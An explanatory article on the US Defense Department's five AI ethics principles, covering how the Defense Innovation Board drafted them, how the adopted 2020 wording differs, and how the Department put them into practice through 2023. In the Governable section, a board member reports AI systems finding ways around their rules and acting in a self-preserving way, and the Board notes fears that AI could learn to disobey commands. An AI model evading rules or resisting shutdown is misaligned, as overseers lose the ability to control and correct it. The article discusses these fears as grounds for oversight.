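# The US Department of Defense's AI Ethics Principles and the Defense Innovation Board

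## Why the Pentagon asked for AI ethics principles, 2018–2019

The DoD AI Ethical Principles are five standards that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has set for its own development and use of artificial intelligence. An outside advisory committee, the Defense Innovation Board, proposed them in October 2019, and the Department adopted them with changed wording in February 2020. In brief:

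- Responsible: people exercise judgment over AI systems and answer for the results.
- Equitable: the Department takes deliberate steps against unintended bias that would harm people.
- Traceable: technical experts understand how a system works, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has a defined use, and the Department tests its safety and security within that use for as long as the system is in service.
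- Governable: a system can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism can shut it down if it misbehaves.

The principles cover office software as well as weapons. A biased model could deny a service member a promotion, and a faulty model used in combat could kill civilians. The Defense Innovation Board also argued in the supporting document to its *AI Principles* (2019) that the Pentagon's use of AI helps set the norm for other countries, because customary international law develops from what states do.

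### The Board and what became of it

The Pentagon set up the Board in 2016 to bring business leaders' thinking into the Department. Its members over the years included the financial-data billionaire Michael Bloomberg and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired it during the ethics study.

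A federal advisory committee can study, consult and recommend, but it cannot decide. The Board's short list of recommendations, also titled *AI Principles*, stated that the Board "does not speak for DoD" and that the Department alone would decide what to do with the advice. Such a committee also works under restrictions. Under the Department of War's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), which governs the Board's successor, members take up written tasks from the Department's leaders and take no part in individual purchases. A Pentagon official approves every agenda, attends every meeting and may adjourn it.

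The Board no longer exists. In early 2021 the new Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, issued a memorandum suspending the Pentagon's advisory committees for a review. The attached list, the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees*, included the Board, whose members had to leave by 16 February. Aviation Week's *Austin Taps Bloomberg To Lead Defense Innovation Board* reports that Austin later let nine committees resume, including the Board, and picked Bloomberg to lead it. Bloomberg took the oath in June 2022. The Board was still giving advice in January 2025, when it recommended a bigger budget for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology firms (Albon, 2025, *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says*).

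Three months later Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the members of nearly all these committees. The order reached every board whose members neither the president nor Congress appoints, as Maher (2025), in *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*, reported, and the Secretary of Defense appointed the Board's. In January 2026 Hegseth merged the Board with the much older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, a step announced in the Department of War's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). ("Department of War" has been the Department's secondary name since September 2025.)

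The new board had 33 members by late May 2026. According to the Department of War, its first assignments concerned a test site at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and the Pentagon's software delivery; none concerned AI ethics. Its meeting of 12 to 14 May was closed to the public (Department of Defense, *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting*, 2026). One closed meeting proves little, since the law on advisory committees allows exceptions to its general rule that meetings be open. The principles did not depend on the Board's survival, because they had been the Department's own policy since February 2020.

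### The request of July 2018

In April 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, a programme that used AI to interpret surveillance video, with Google as a contractor. A year later The New York Times reported that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter asking the company to pull out. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. The Washington Times (2018) reported that they wanted a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology, and that they warned Maven would "irreparably damage" the company's image. About 4,000 employees eventually signed.

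Google defended the contract as only a test on unclassified images. In a statement reprinted by Fortune (2018), a spokesperson said the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Human review did not rule out offensive use, because a reviewer can pass a flagged image to someone who orders a strike. A wider petition also went to IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons.

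In July 2018 the Pentagon's leaders asked the Board for ethics principles. According to Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Secretary of Defense Jim Mattis made the request after the Google revolt because the military needed Silicon Valley's talent and feared more resistance of the same kind. Klare also saw the request as a response to the public campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Klare is an arms control specialist who took part in the Board's consultations, so this account of the Pentagon's motives is not neutral. But the dates fit, and the Board's own description of the Pentagon's position supports the main point, that the Pentagon needed engineers to be willing to work for it. The Defense Innovation Board wrote that private companies had led innovation in computing since the early 1980s and now held the data, the intellectual property and the skilled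 people. For the first time in recent history, neither the Pentagon nor its traditional suppliers had favourable access to the newest work.

(The engineers' leverage may have been temporary. In May 2026 Google went ahead with a new Pentagon AI deal despite strong opposition from its staff, according to Fortune (2026).)

In its 2018 AI Strategy, the Pentagon had also promised to set out "guiding principles for using AI in a lawful and ethical manner", and it made leadership in military ethics and AI safety one of the strategy's five pillars. In Section 238 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, the yearly law that sets military policy, Congress put one senior official in charge of coordinating the Pentagon's AI work. It also required that official to work with others to develop "appropriate ethical, legal and other policies" for using AI in operations.

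The statutory duty fell to Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the Pentagon founded in 2018 to lead its AI work. The Board described its study as support for that mandate. It also had "a little bit of a role in suggesting and promoting" the center, Schmidt said in remarks published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer replaced the JAIC in 2022, and the Pentagon has since rebranded that office on President Trump's orders (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

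### The rules already in force

Military AI was not lawless in 2018. The law of war, the body of international law on the conduct of armed conflict, binds US forces whatever technology they use. It consists of treaties such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions and of customary law, and the Pentagon's manual rests it on five principles:

- Military necessity justifies the measures needed to defeat the enemy quickly and efficiently, unless the law forbids them.
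- Humanity forbids suffering and destruction beyond what a legitimate military purpose requires.
- Distinction obliges forces to tell combatants from civilians, and protected objects from unprotected ones.
- Proportionality rules out unreasonable or excessive action, even where some action is justified.
- Honour demands a degree of fairness and mutual respect between opposing forces.

The Pentagon interprets the law as placing these duties on people, not as requiring a weapon to determine whether its target is military. The person using the weapon must hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That person may also have to take more care as the weapon does more on its own, for instance by monitoring it or building in a timer that switches it off. Under the same interpretation, commanders may use AI to help them make decisions. Before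 the Pentagon fields a weapon with AI functions, its reviewers must check that the weapon is neither inherently indiscriminate nor calculated to cause unnecessary suffering.

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, dealt specifically with autonomy in weapons. It defined an autonomous weapon as one which, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This included weapons that a human supervises and can override, if they could select and engage targets without further human input. Mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and unarmed drones did not count. The central requirement was that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

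The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide case by case how much human judgment is enough, and it does not require a human decision before each strike. At United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, US diplomats conceded that some would find the word too vague. They argued, reasonably, that the right level of human judgment depends on what the weapon does, how near civilians are, how fast the situation may change and how the operator can control the weapon. The Board kept the wording and extended it from weapons to all of the Department's AI.

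### Why the Board separated AI from autonomy

The Board insisted that "AI is not the same thing as autonomy". The 2012 Directive classifies weapons by their behaviour, whatever software produces it. The Board's examples included Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two drones that the US Air Force developed in the 1980s to attack enemy radars. Both would have met the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, though neither used AI. The Board also cited the Navy's Sea Hunter and Orca, two unmanned vessels for hunting submarines. They can carry AI but had no weapons, so they did not need senior-level approval under the Directive.

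A policy on autonomous weapons could not serve as a policy on AI. The Board expected most of the Pentagon's AI to have nothing to do with lethal force and to be used for tasks such as predicting when equipment needs repair, moving supplies, supporting medical care or sorting personnel files. The law of war offers little guidance on promotion decisions, and the Board noted that the Department had no formal ethics framework for non-combat work. The Board chose a correspondingly broad definition of AI, as a range of information-processing techniques for performing a goal-oriented task, together with the means to reason in pursuit of it. This covers the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades as well as machine learning, in which software learns from data.

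Even in combat, the older rules left questions open. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make, such as taking a turtle for a rifle, and researchers had not yet worked out how to test machine-learning systems properly. Systems on opposing sides might also react to each other so fast that they start a "flash war" before anyone can step in. At the public vote, the Board's members said they meant their principles only for new questions of this sort (Department of Defense, *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines*, 2019).

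The separation also affected how the Board responded to some members of the public who said international law should ban autonomous weapons in advance. The Board recorded the demand in a footnote and referred readers to its appendix on the law of war. It proposed conditions on the use of AI and left the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons in place.

### The study and its critics

The study took 15 months. Schmidt gave the work to the Board's science and technology subcommittee, and Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the Board for the project, wrote the supporting document with its members. The Pentagon formed an informal working group that met monthly and included about 25 of its organisations, along with officials from partner countries.

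The Board held three expert roundtables in 2019, at Harvard in January, Carnegie Mellon in March and Stanford in April. It planned a public listening session alongside each, but it could not publish the legally required notice for the Harvard session during a federal government shutdown, so it held only two. The Board drew on more than 100 experts inside and outside government and on almost 200 pages of public comments.

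The guests included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Frank Long of Google, retired general John Allen, and Neil Davison, a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross. The critics included Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants the treaty ban, and Klare, who was at the Arms Control Association. The association also submitted a statement asking for human control over all weapons and for autonomous systems to shut down automatically if they lose contact with their operators. Board member Michael McQuade said the views ran "up to and including people who believe there is no ethical use of AI". The Board said that taking part did not mean endorsing the result.

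The critics' influence on the principles is harder to establish. The Board says it began drafting after the roundtables and listening sessions, so most outside participants spoke before there was a text to criticise, though some outside experts reviewed the document later. By contrast, more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials got to "cross-examine" the draft principles and point out where they might hamper operations. The Board also tested the principles in a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses, and in a table-top exercise built on realistic policy scenarios. Klare reported one late change towards what the arms controllers wanted, in the shutdown language of the fifth principle, but he credited it to members of the Board.

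The Board unanimously approved the five principles at a public meeting at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. The principles then went to the Secretary of Defense, who could accept, modify or reject them.

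## The five principles as proposed in October 2019 and adopted in February 2020

Secretary of Defense Mark Esper accepted all five principles, with some changes to the Board's wording. On 24 February 2020 Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's chief information officer, announced that Esper had told him to adopt them formally for both combat and non-combat uses. According to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020), Shanahan attributed most of the rewording to lawyers adapting the text to the Department, and maintained that it kept the Board's "spirit and intent". That is fair for most of the text, but a few edits changed what the Department was promising.

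The table compares the Board's proposal with the official text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Words outside quotation marks are paraphrased.

| Principle | The Board, October 2019 | The Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Human beings "should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and stay "responsible for the development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems | "DoD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and stay "responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities" |
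| Equitable | The Department should take "deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" in combat and non-combat AI that "would inadvertently cause harm to persons" | The Department "will take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" in its AI capabilities |
| Traceable | The Department's "AI engineering discipline should be sufficiently advanced" for "technical experts" to have "an appropriate understanding" of its AI, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | The Department will develop and deploy AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of it, with the same auditable material |
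| Reliable | Systems should have "an explicit, well-defined domain of use", with their "safety, security, and robustness" tested and assured there throughout their lives | AI "will have explicit, well-defined uses", with its "safety, security, and effectiveness" subject to testing and assurance in those uses throughout its life |
| Governable | Systems should be able to "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption", and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | AI will be able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences", with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that show "unintended behavior" |

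The Department made two changes across all five principles. It replaced "should" with "will" in the Board's text, which had presented the principles as a goal, and it replaced "AI systems" with "AI capabilities", a term the announcement does not define. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check* reports that the Board had cut a list of 25 drafts to these five. The Board expected some principles to override others in some settings, but neither the Board nor the Department ranked them.

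Adoption made the Board's advice Department policy but not law, and a later Secretary could change it. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, would require AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles.

Shanahan said the principles were already helping to win back technology companies, where "there was a thirst for having this discussion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war*.

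### Responsible

In its supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board started from a legal point. People have rights and duties, while AI systems are tools and have neither, so a person must answer for whatever a system does. Machine learning makes this harder, because people may not be able to tell when a system is failing or has strayed outside the conditions it was built for. The Board described three layers of responsibility:

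- Before use, it lies with the people who specify, design, buy and test a system and train others to use it. The Board wanted them to settle their duties at the outset, because organisations often trace responsibility only once something has gone wrong.
- During hostilities, it lies with commanders and operators. Borrowing from theories of consent, the Board reasoned that a commander's choice to use a system should be voluntary, intentional and informed. That takes training, information about how the system behaves and a clear chain of command.
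- After hostilities, the military can hold its own people to account under the law of war and military law, and the United States as a state answers for internationally wrongful acts.

The Board also noted that the government shields some defence suppliers from liability for harm to third parties, which may encourage them to take more risks in development.

The adopted text adds "care" and specifies more precisely who must exercise judgment, but "DoD personnel" excludes the contractors' engineers, who do much of the work in the first layer. The removal of "outcomes" matters more, because an official can accept responsibility for using a promotion model according to the rules and still deny responsibility for the careers it wrongly ended. The deletion matters less in combat, where the law of war governs attacks regardless of the principle.

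The Board took judgment over force to include the option of not using it. It wanted decision-makers to have "off-ramps", meaning political or diplomatic ways out of a crisis. These take time, and AI systems reacting to an enemy's systems may not leave enough of it. Stock exchanges address a similar problem with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices hit a set threshold. The Board suggested military equivalents, such as caps on the force a system may use, separation between AI cyber systems, and several layers of authorisation, but neither the proposed nor the adopted version of the principle mentions them.

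Most of the early criticism concerned the word "appropriate". In the Los Angeles Times, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who studies military AI, called the principles "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and said the word was open to many interpretations. Shanahan replied that the breadth was deliberate, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain the military.

The Board's own defence was to quote the 2016 US statement at the United Nations talks. The diplomats had argued that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that the standard has to be flexible enough to cover future technologies. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, objected at the time that the US had not made clear how much human judgment an individual attack would need to be permissible.

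The US argument explains why one fixed level would not suit every weapon, but it does not answer the objection. A standard can vary with context and still have a minimum. Without a minimum, neither a commander nor an outside reviewer can show that the level of judgment in a given case was too low.

### Equitable

The Defense Innovation Board called this principle "equitable" and avoided "fairness", the term AI researchers usually use. Its reason was that the military seeks an unfair advantage, partly to deter adversaries from starting a fight. Klare traced the principle to worries that Google's protesting employees had raised about bias in target identification. The Board thought the principle might apply more to non-combat systems, since the Department already intends to harm its adversaries where that is legal and ethical.

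The Board's main example came from Idaho's Medicaid programme, which provides public health coverage. In 2016 a judge ruled in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state had violated due process by using an automated tool to allocate benefits to adults with developmental disabilities. The state had not disclosed the formula to the recipients. An examination of the tool found flawed data, statistical errors and disproportionate results for different groups. The Board conceded in a footnote that the tool may have been only a mathematical formula, not AI. The comparison still holds, because the Pentagon's personnel tools would also draw on old records. Amazon had recently scrapped an experimental recruitment model because it favoured men, having been trained on ten years of applications that came mostly from men.

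The Board wanted the Department to check such tools for bias, tell personnel when it would stop using their data, and let them dispute a tool's evaluation of them. It was also concerned that predictive models could lead superiors to unfairly treat people who had done nothing wrong.

Both texts refer only to "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate. The Board wanted targeting systems to be "appropriately biased" so that they identify enemy combatants more successfully and spare civilians.

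"Minimize" is weaker than "avoid" but more realistic. The Board acknowledges in its footnotes that every system has some bias, because somebody chose its data and its measures of success. Without the proposal's clause about harm to persons, the adopted principle covers all unintended bias, harmful or not, but programme managers can no longer use it to decide which biases to address first.

### Traceable

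The Defense Innovation Board chose this word to match the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The United States had approved those principles in May 2019. The Board's reasoning covers a system from development into service.

The Board recommended keeping a datasheet for each dataset during development, an idea from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues. A datasheet records why, when and from which population the data was collected, how it was cleaned and labelled, what it is suitable for and when to stop using it. The Pentagon both creates and uses datasets, so it would have to write datasheets as well as read them.

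Development records are not enough for a model that keeps learning from streaming data, because nobody can trace everything that goes into it. For these models the Board suggested automatic probing, in which software regularly gives the deployed system made-up cases and stores its answers. Engineers can check this record of the system's behaviour for bias, brittleness or drift from its training conditions. Reviews after each mission are another option, but they require stored data, and small devices in the field have little room for it. The Board also wanted logs of who used a system and for what purpose, so that a tool approved for one job is not used for another without anyone noticing.

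Navy Times reported that Shanahan cited this principle as one where the Department had gone further than the Board, because "relevant personnel" is broader than "technical experts". He had a point, since the new phrase can include commanders and operators, and the Board had argued elsewhere in its document that they and their legal advisers need to understand the technology under their authority. But an appropriate understanding for an operator may be quite shallow, and the adopted text no longer names anyone who must understand the system as an engineer would.

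The other edit shifts the principle from a standard for the Department's engineering as a whole to one for how it develops and deploys AI, which makes it easier to check against an individual project. In the Los Angeles Times, law professor Rebecca Crootof called the adoption a good first step, but said the military would have to show that it could critically evaluate the huge data sets its AI uses.

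### Reliable

Conventional testing assumes that the system the testers examined is the one the troops will get. A model that learns in service breaks this assumption, and the Defense Innovation Board called traditional techniques "insufficient" for such systems. It gave several reasons:

- The range of conditions in which the system will work can be incredibly difficult to define.
- Some verification has to take place while the system is running. That could complicate the legal review of weapons.
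- A predictive model may have no known right answer against which testers can check its output.
- Several AI systems working together can get into more states than anyone can test or simulate. The Board admitted that adequate testing of such combinations "may in fact be impossible".

Even a model that developers freeze before deployment needs new verification methods. The Board called for more simulation, for deliberate attempts to break systems, and for testing throughout a system's life. It also wanted the amount of testing to match the risk. It wrote that perhaps no assurance is required where no life, well-being or property is at risk, which is hard to reconcile with a principle under which every system must be tested.

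These small changes in wording weaken the principle. A "domain of use" includes the conditions in which a system works as well as its purpose, while a "use" can be the purpose alone. On a narrow reading, a system could therefore move to a new climate or face a new enemy without leaving its defined use. Robustness is the ability to cope with odd or hostile inputs, and a system can be effective in ordinary conditions without it. "Security", which stayed in the text, covers some hostile inputs, but not fog or an unfamiliar landscape.

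This principle lets the Department decide how to use AI. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) objected that the text places no restrictions on how the military can use AI in war. The Defense Innovation Board probably would not have disputed this, since it wrote in its recommendations that it designed the principles "neither to gloss over contentious issues nor restrict the Department's capabilities".

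The Board did not propose a ban even for nuclear weapons. In 2019 two scholars associated with the US Air Force had argued for an AI-based nuclear command system akin to Russia's "dead hand". The Board recorded in a footnote that Shanahan and a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, Robert Work, personally thought nobody should deploy such a system, but it said nothing further on the subject. The closest it came to a prohibition was a remark in the supporting document that the Department should not use a system whose full deployment may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, and the adopted principles contain no equivalent.

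### Governable

The Defense Innovation Board assumed that AI systems would fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It wanted designers to list possible failures in advance, including enemy manipulation, influences the model had left out and changes the system made to itself, and to isolate systems so that one failure would not spread. In risky applications, a system should detect when it has left its intended domain, then either refer to a human operator or stop.

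Stopping a system while it is still learning can distort what it learns. The Board cited research showing that reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error, can still learn the best behaviour even when their operators interrupt them.

At the October 2019 meeting, the members' deliberations "swirled around the 'off switch question'", according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Danny Hillis, a member, said the AI systems he builds find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them", and that some of their behaviour is "kind of self-preserving". He wanted a reliable switch that a person or an automatic mechanism could trigger. Milo Medin, a Google vice-president, compared the switch to a separate processor that supervises ordinary software and stops it from ever taking a forbidden action.

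The draft presented to the Board had called only for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems. Klare reported that some members thought this left too much to chance. The Board then added "human or automated". Four months later the Department removed the phrase, leaving the adopted clause almost the same as the draft.

The deletion removed the clause's only mention of a human being, but it changed less than it seems to, because "human or automated" already allowed a switch that only a machine can trigger. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* observed that the Board had accepted this because waiting for a person would in many cases defeat the purpose of a fast weapon. Schmidt spoke at the time of human control as a line that "should not be crossed", but according to the supporting document, people cannot be in the loop all the time. On a plain reading,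 both versions permit a system that no person can switch off, provided an automatic mechanism can.

Deleting "escalatory" did not narrow the principle either, since unintended escalation is still "unintended behavior", but it removed the explicit reference to the danger that most concerned arms controllers. "Unintended consequences" is broader than "harm or disruption" and, read literally, would require a system to avoid even harmless ones.

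The Board also explained in a footnote why it had not required that people be able to disable every AI system completely. It reasoned that the military already has systems without AI that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter standard for AI could constrain the military. This is consistent, but a conventional missile that cannot be recalled is at least fairly predictable, whereas the Board expected AI to fail in surprising ways. The Board also wrote in the footnote that it was "not unreasonable" to fear that AI systems could learn to disobey commands, which seems a good reason for a stricter standard.

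### A hypothetical example

Suppose the Air Force buys an image classifier that scans drone video and flags vehicles resembling missile launchers for an analyst to review. The requirements below combine the adopted text with the Board's reasoning.

Under the reliable principle, the programme office would write down the intended use, such as flagging vehicles in daytime video of desert roads, and test the classifier on it before deployment and after each update. If the squadron then moved to a snowy forest, the classifier would clearly need new tests under the Board's phrase "domain of use". Under the adopted wording, an officer in a hurry could argue that no new tests are needed because the use is still flagging vehicles.

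Traceability would require a datasheet showing where the training images came from and who labelled them. The datasheet might show that the set contains very few farm lorries, which can look like launchers from above. Both the analyst and the engineers would need to know this, along with how often the classifier raises false alarms.

The classifier should be biased towards launchers, since it is built to find them. But if one farming community's lorries were missing from the training images, and the classifier therefore flags them far more often than other civilian vehicles, that bias is unintended and could get people killed. The equitable principle would require the Department to look for such bias and reduce it.

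To meet the "responsible" principle, the Department would name the people who approve the classifier, check its flags and order any strike. The analyst would also need enough time and other evidence to disagree with the classifier. An analyst who receives 500 flags an hour is not exercising much judgment, though the Department would decide whether that level is "appropriate".

Finally, the governable principle would require a way to detect trouble, such as a sudden jump in the number of flags, and to shut the classifier off. This is easy while its only output is a list for the analyst, but becomes harder if somebody later feeds the flags straight into software that redirects other drones, because the shutdown then has to reach that software too. None of the five principles gives a maximum rate of false alarms, so the programme office would have to set one.

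## Turning the principles into procedures, 2020–2024

The Defense Innovation Board attached twelve recommendations to its proposal, on the view that ethics is "a set of purposeful activities and ongoing inquiries" as well as a collection of ideas. They fall into four groups:

- Authority: issue the principles as formal policy, set up a senior steering committee under the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and have the JAIC assess whether the Department applies them.
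- Risk and testing: sort the Department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk, define reliability benchmarks (including comparisons with human performance), and improve test and evaluation.
- People: train everyone from junior personnel to senior leaders, and build up AI engineering as a discipline.
- Research: study how AI affects deterrence and escalation, make AI results easier to reproduce, fund a multi-university project on AI safety, and hold an annual conference on the subject.

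Esper's memorandum of 21 February 2020 gave the Board the formal policy it had asked for, but a memorandum alone could not "ensure the lasting nature" of the principles, which the Board had also requested.

The Board wanted the steering committee to consist of senior officials who would keep AI projects consistent with the principles. The Department created a lower-ranking group for this work in 2021, made up of colonels, navy captains and civilians of similar grade who worked through the JAIC's director. Such a group can coordinate offices, but it would struggle to stop a project that a four-star general wanted.

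The Board meant the risk taxonomy to let mature, low-risk tools through quickly and concentrate scrutiny on the dangerous ones, but it was slow to arrive. Three years later, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* reported that there was still no systematic way to decide how much ethical review a project needed. The risk guide that the Department published in 2023 helps a team examine its own project but does not rank the Department's uses of AI against each other.

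Testing also remained unfinished. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were still looking for a system that could check new models against "mission-specific benchmarks". This was partly a new problem, because models had changed a great deal since 2019.

### The May 2021 memorandum and its six tenets

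On 26 May 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the five principles and gave the programme for applying them a name, Responsible AI. The memorandum, from the Department of Defense (2021), covers AI "of any scale" and sets six tenets:

- Governance: the Department and its components (the military services, agencies and other major parts) set up oversight, accountability, clear policies and incentives to adopt Responsible AI.
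- Warfighter trust: troops receive training, and a testing framework combines real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle: the Department develops tools, policies and guidance for managing risk from the start of a purchase to the end of a product's life.
- Requirements validation: Responsible AI becomes part of the formal statement of what a new system must do.
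- Responsible AI ecosystem: the Department works with universities, companies, other agencies and allies, and promotes international norms.
- AI workforce: the Department recruits, trains and keeps people who understand Responsible AI.

The tenets describe the kind of organisation that could build and use AI as the principles say it should. The tenet on requirements validation matters a lot in practice because contractors build major systems to performance requirements approved by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers. If those requirements don't include auditable data, the Department may have to pay extra for it later or do without.

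The memorandum also gave components 14 days to name members of the new Responsible AI Working Council, and the JAIC another 30 days to train them. The council then had to produce a workforce plan, a report on acquisition and a full implementation strategy. The memorandum did not order the research programme or the annual conference that the Board had recommended.

### The Pathway and its 64 lines of effort

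The implementation strategy was due within 150 days, by 23 October 2021. Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022, eight months late. By then the JAIC had merged with three other organisations into the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO).

The Pathway breaks the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigns each to one or more Pentagon offices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, describes the arrangement as centralised guidance with decentralised execution. The CDAO writes policy and provides tools, while the components carry out their lines of effort and find the people and money themselves. Four pieces of this work give an idea of the range:

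- Components had to name officials to lead Responsible AI. CDAO officials told GAO that this was among the first tasks finished.
- The CDAO had to build a toolkit for project teams.
- The Department had to standardise its terms. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* called this a foundational task, and judged the principles insufficient on their own to guide development, acquisition and operations.
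- Acquisition officials had to prepare standard contract language, including terms for independent government testing and for remedies when a vendor's product could not be used consistently with the principles.

Decentralising the work makes sense in a department that buys both payroll software and missiles, but it also lets a component rank Responsible AI below everything else it has to fund.

### The Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets

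The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had started working on the principles earlier, in March 2020, because companies bidding for its contracts wanted to know what the principles required of them. It published its Responsible AI Guidelines on 15 November 2021, after 18 months of work with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and others (Vergun, *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'*).

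The guidelines are worksheets that the company, the program manager and the military customer work through together. Their questions follow three phases:

- Planning: What is the task, how will the team measure success, and how do people do the job now? Where does the data come from, and is it relevant? Who will use the system, and whom might it harm?
- Development: How will the team stop people from manipulating the data or the outputs? Who may change the system? How can users check its results, and how will outsiders audit it?
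- Deployment: Does new data make the system perform worse? Have conditions changed so that the model's assumptions no longer hold? Is the team still checking for harm?

These questions can change a decision. Jared Dunnmon, the Unit's technical director for AI, told Federal News Network that some people looked at the work needed to maintain an AI system and doubted the system was worth it. The Unit responded that this "may be the right answer". Dunnmon gave no figures for how often this happened.

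VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2021) noted that the guidelines do not address autonomous weapons. Bryce Goodman, a co-author, conceded that the guidelines could not reliably fix biased data or a badly chosen algorithm, and that it might be impossible to deploy some proposed national security systems responsibly.

In 2022, 11 companies tried the worksheets on live prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit estimated that each worksheet took two to six hours, though riskier projects could need far more. Some companies at first gave answers too short to assess. One hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias, for fear of revealing commercial secrets. The Unit promised confidentiality and asked for the metrics instead of the source code, which resolved the company's concern.

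The worksheets also confused company lawyers, who could not tell whether they were law. The worksheets are not law, but a contract can require a company to complete them. A properly completed worksheet showed that the team had found and recorded problems, not that it had solved them.

The Unit's most worrying findings were about systems already in use. In many cases the Department lacked the people or tools to monitor a vendor's model and relied on the vendor to do it. Military customers rarely set money aside for monitoring. The Unit knew of no audit of a deployed AI system in the Department, nearly three years after the Department had promised auditable methods and data.

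The Unit also saw that companies with a better grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and suggested treating that grasp as a sign of technical competence in bids. That is plausible, but the sample was 11 companies and the Unit judged both qualities itself.

### One project through the three phases

When the Defense Innovation Unit published the guidelines, it documented two projects, one of which helped pathologists detect cancer. According to the Unit's *Augmented Reality Microscope*, ten military and veterans' medical facilities have since added the AI to their workflow for a study, in which pathologists receive its output to support their decisions.

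The other, Countering Foreign Malign Influence, searched public and commercially available data for international criminals who hide their identities. Quantifind, the contractor, gave its account in *New Guidelines Help Operationalize The Defense Department's “Ethical Principles for AI”*.

In the planning phase, the team had to define the task. The software would build a knowledge graph, a network of people and organisations and the relationships between them. Analysts already looked for these relationships by hand, but had more material than they could read. Quantifind found that answering questions in advance helped both sides get known problems "on the table". An obvious harm to consider at this stage is that the software could wrongly link an innocent person to a criminal network.

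During development, the team had to choose between language models, weighing the better performance of larger ones against the risk that they would introduce biases and erratic results. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this choice because a model could improve overall while getting worse at, for example, telling apart people with similar names in one language. The equitable principle would require the team to check for that.

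Once such a system is in use, the team has to keep measuring both the individual models and the whole chain. Suppose one model recognises names correctly 95% of the time and another matches those names to the right people 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 90% of the time.

The project suggests that a willing company can use the worksheets. It is weaker evidence that the worksheets improved the product, because Quantifind was promoting its own work, published no before-and-after error rates, and reported that the guidelines mirrored many of its existing practices.

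### The 2023 Toolkit

The CDAO released its Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. It built on the Unit's worksheets, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and an engineering standard for ethical design, according to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. The Toolkit combines assessment questions with a catalogue of more than 70 tools, and covers a project from the first idea to use.

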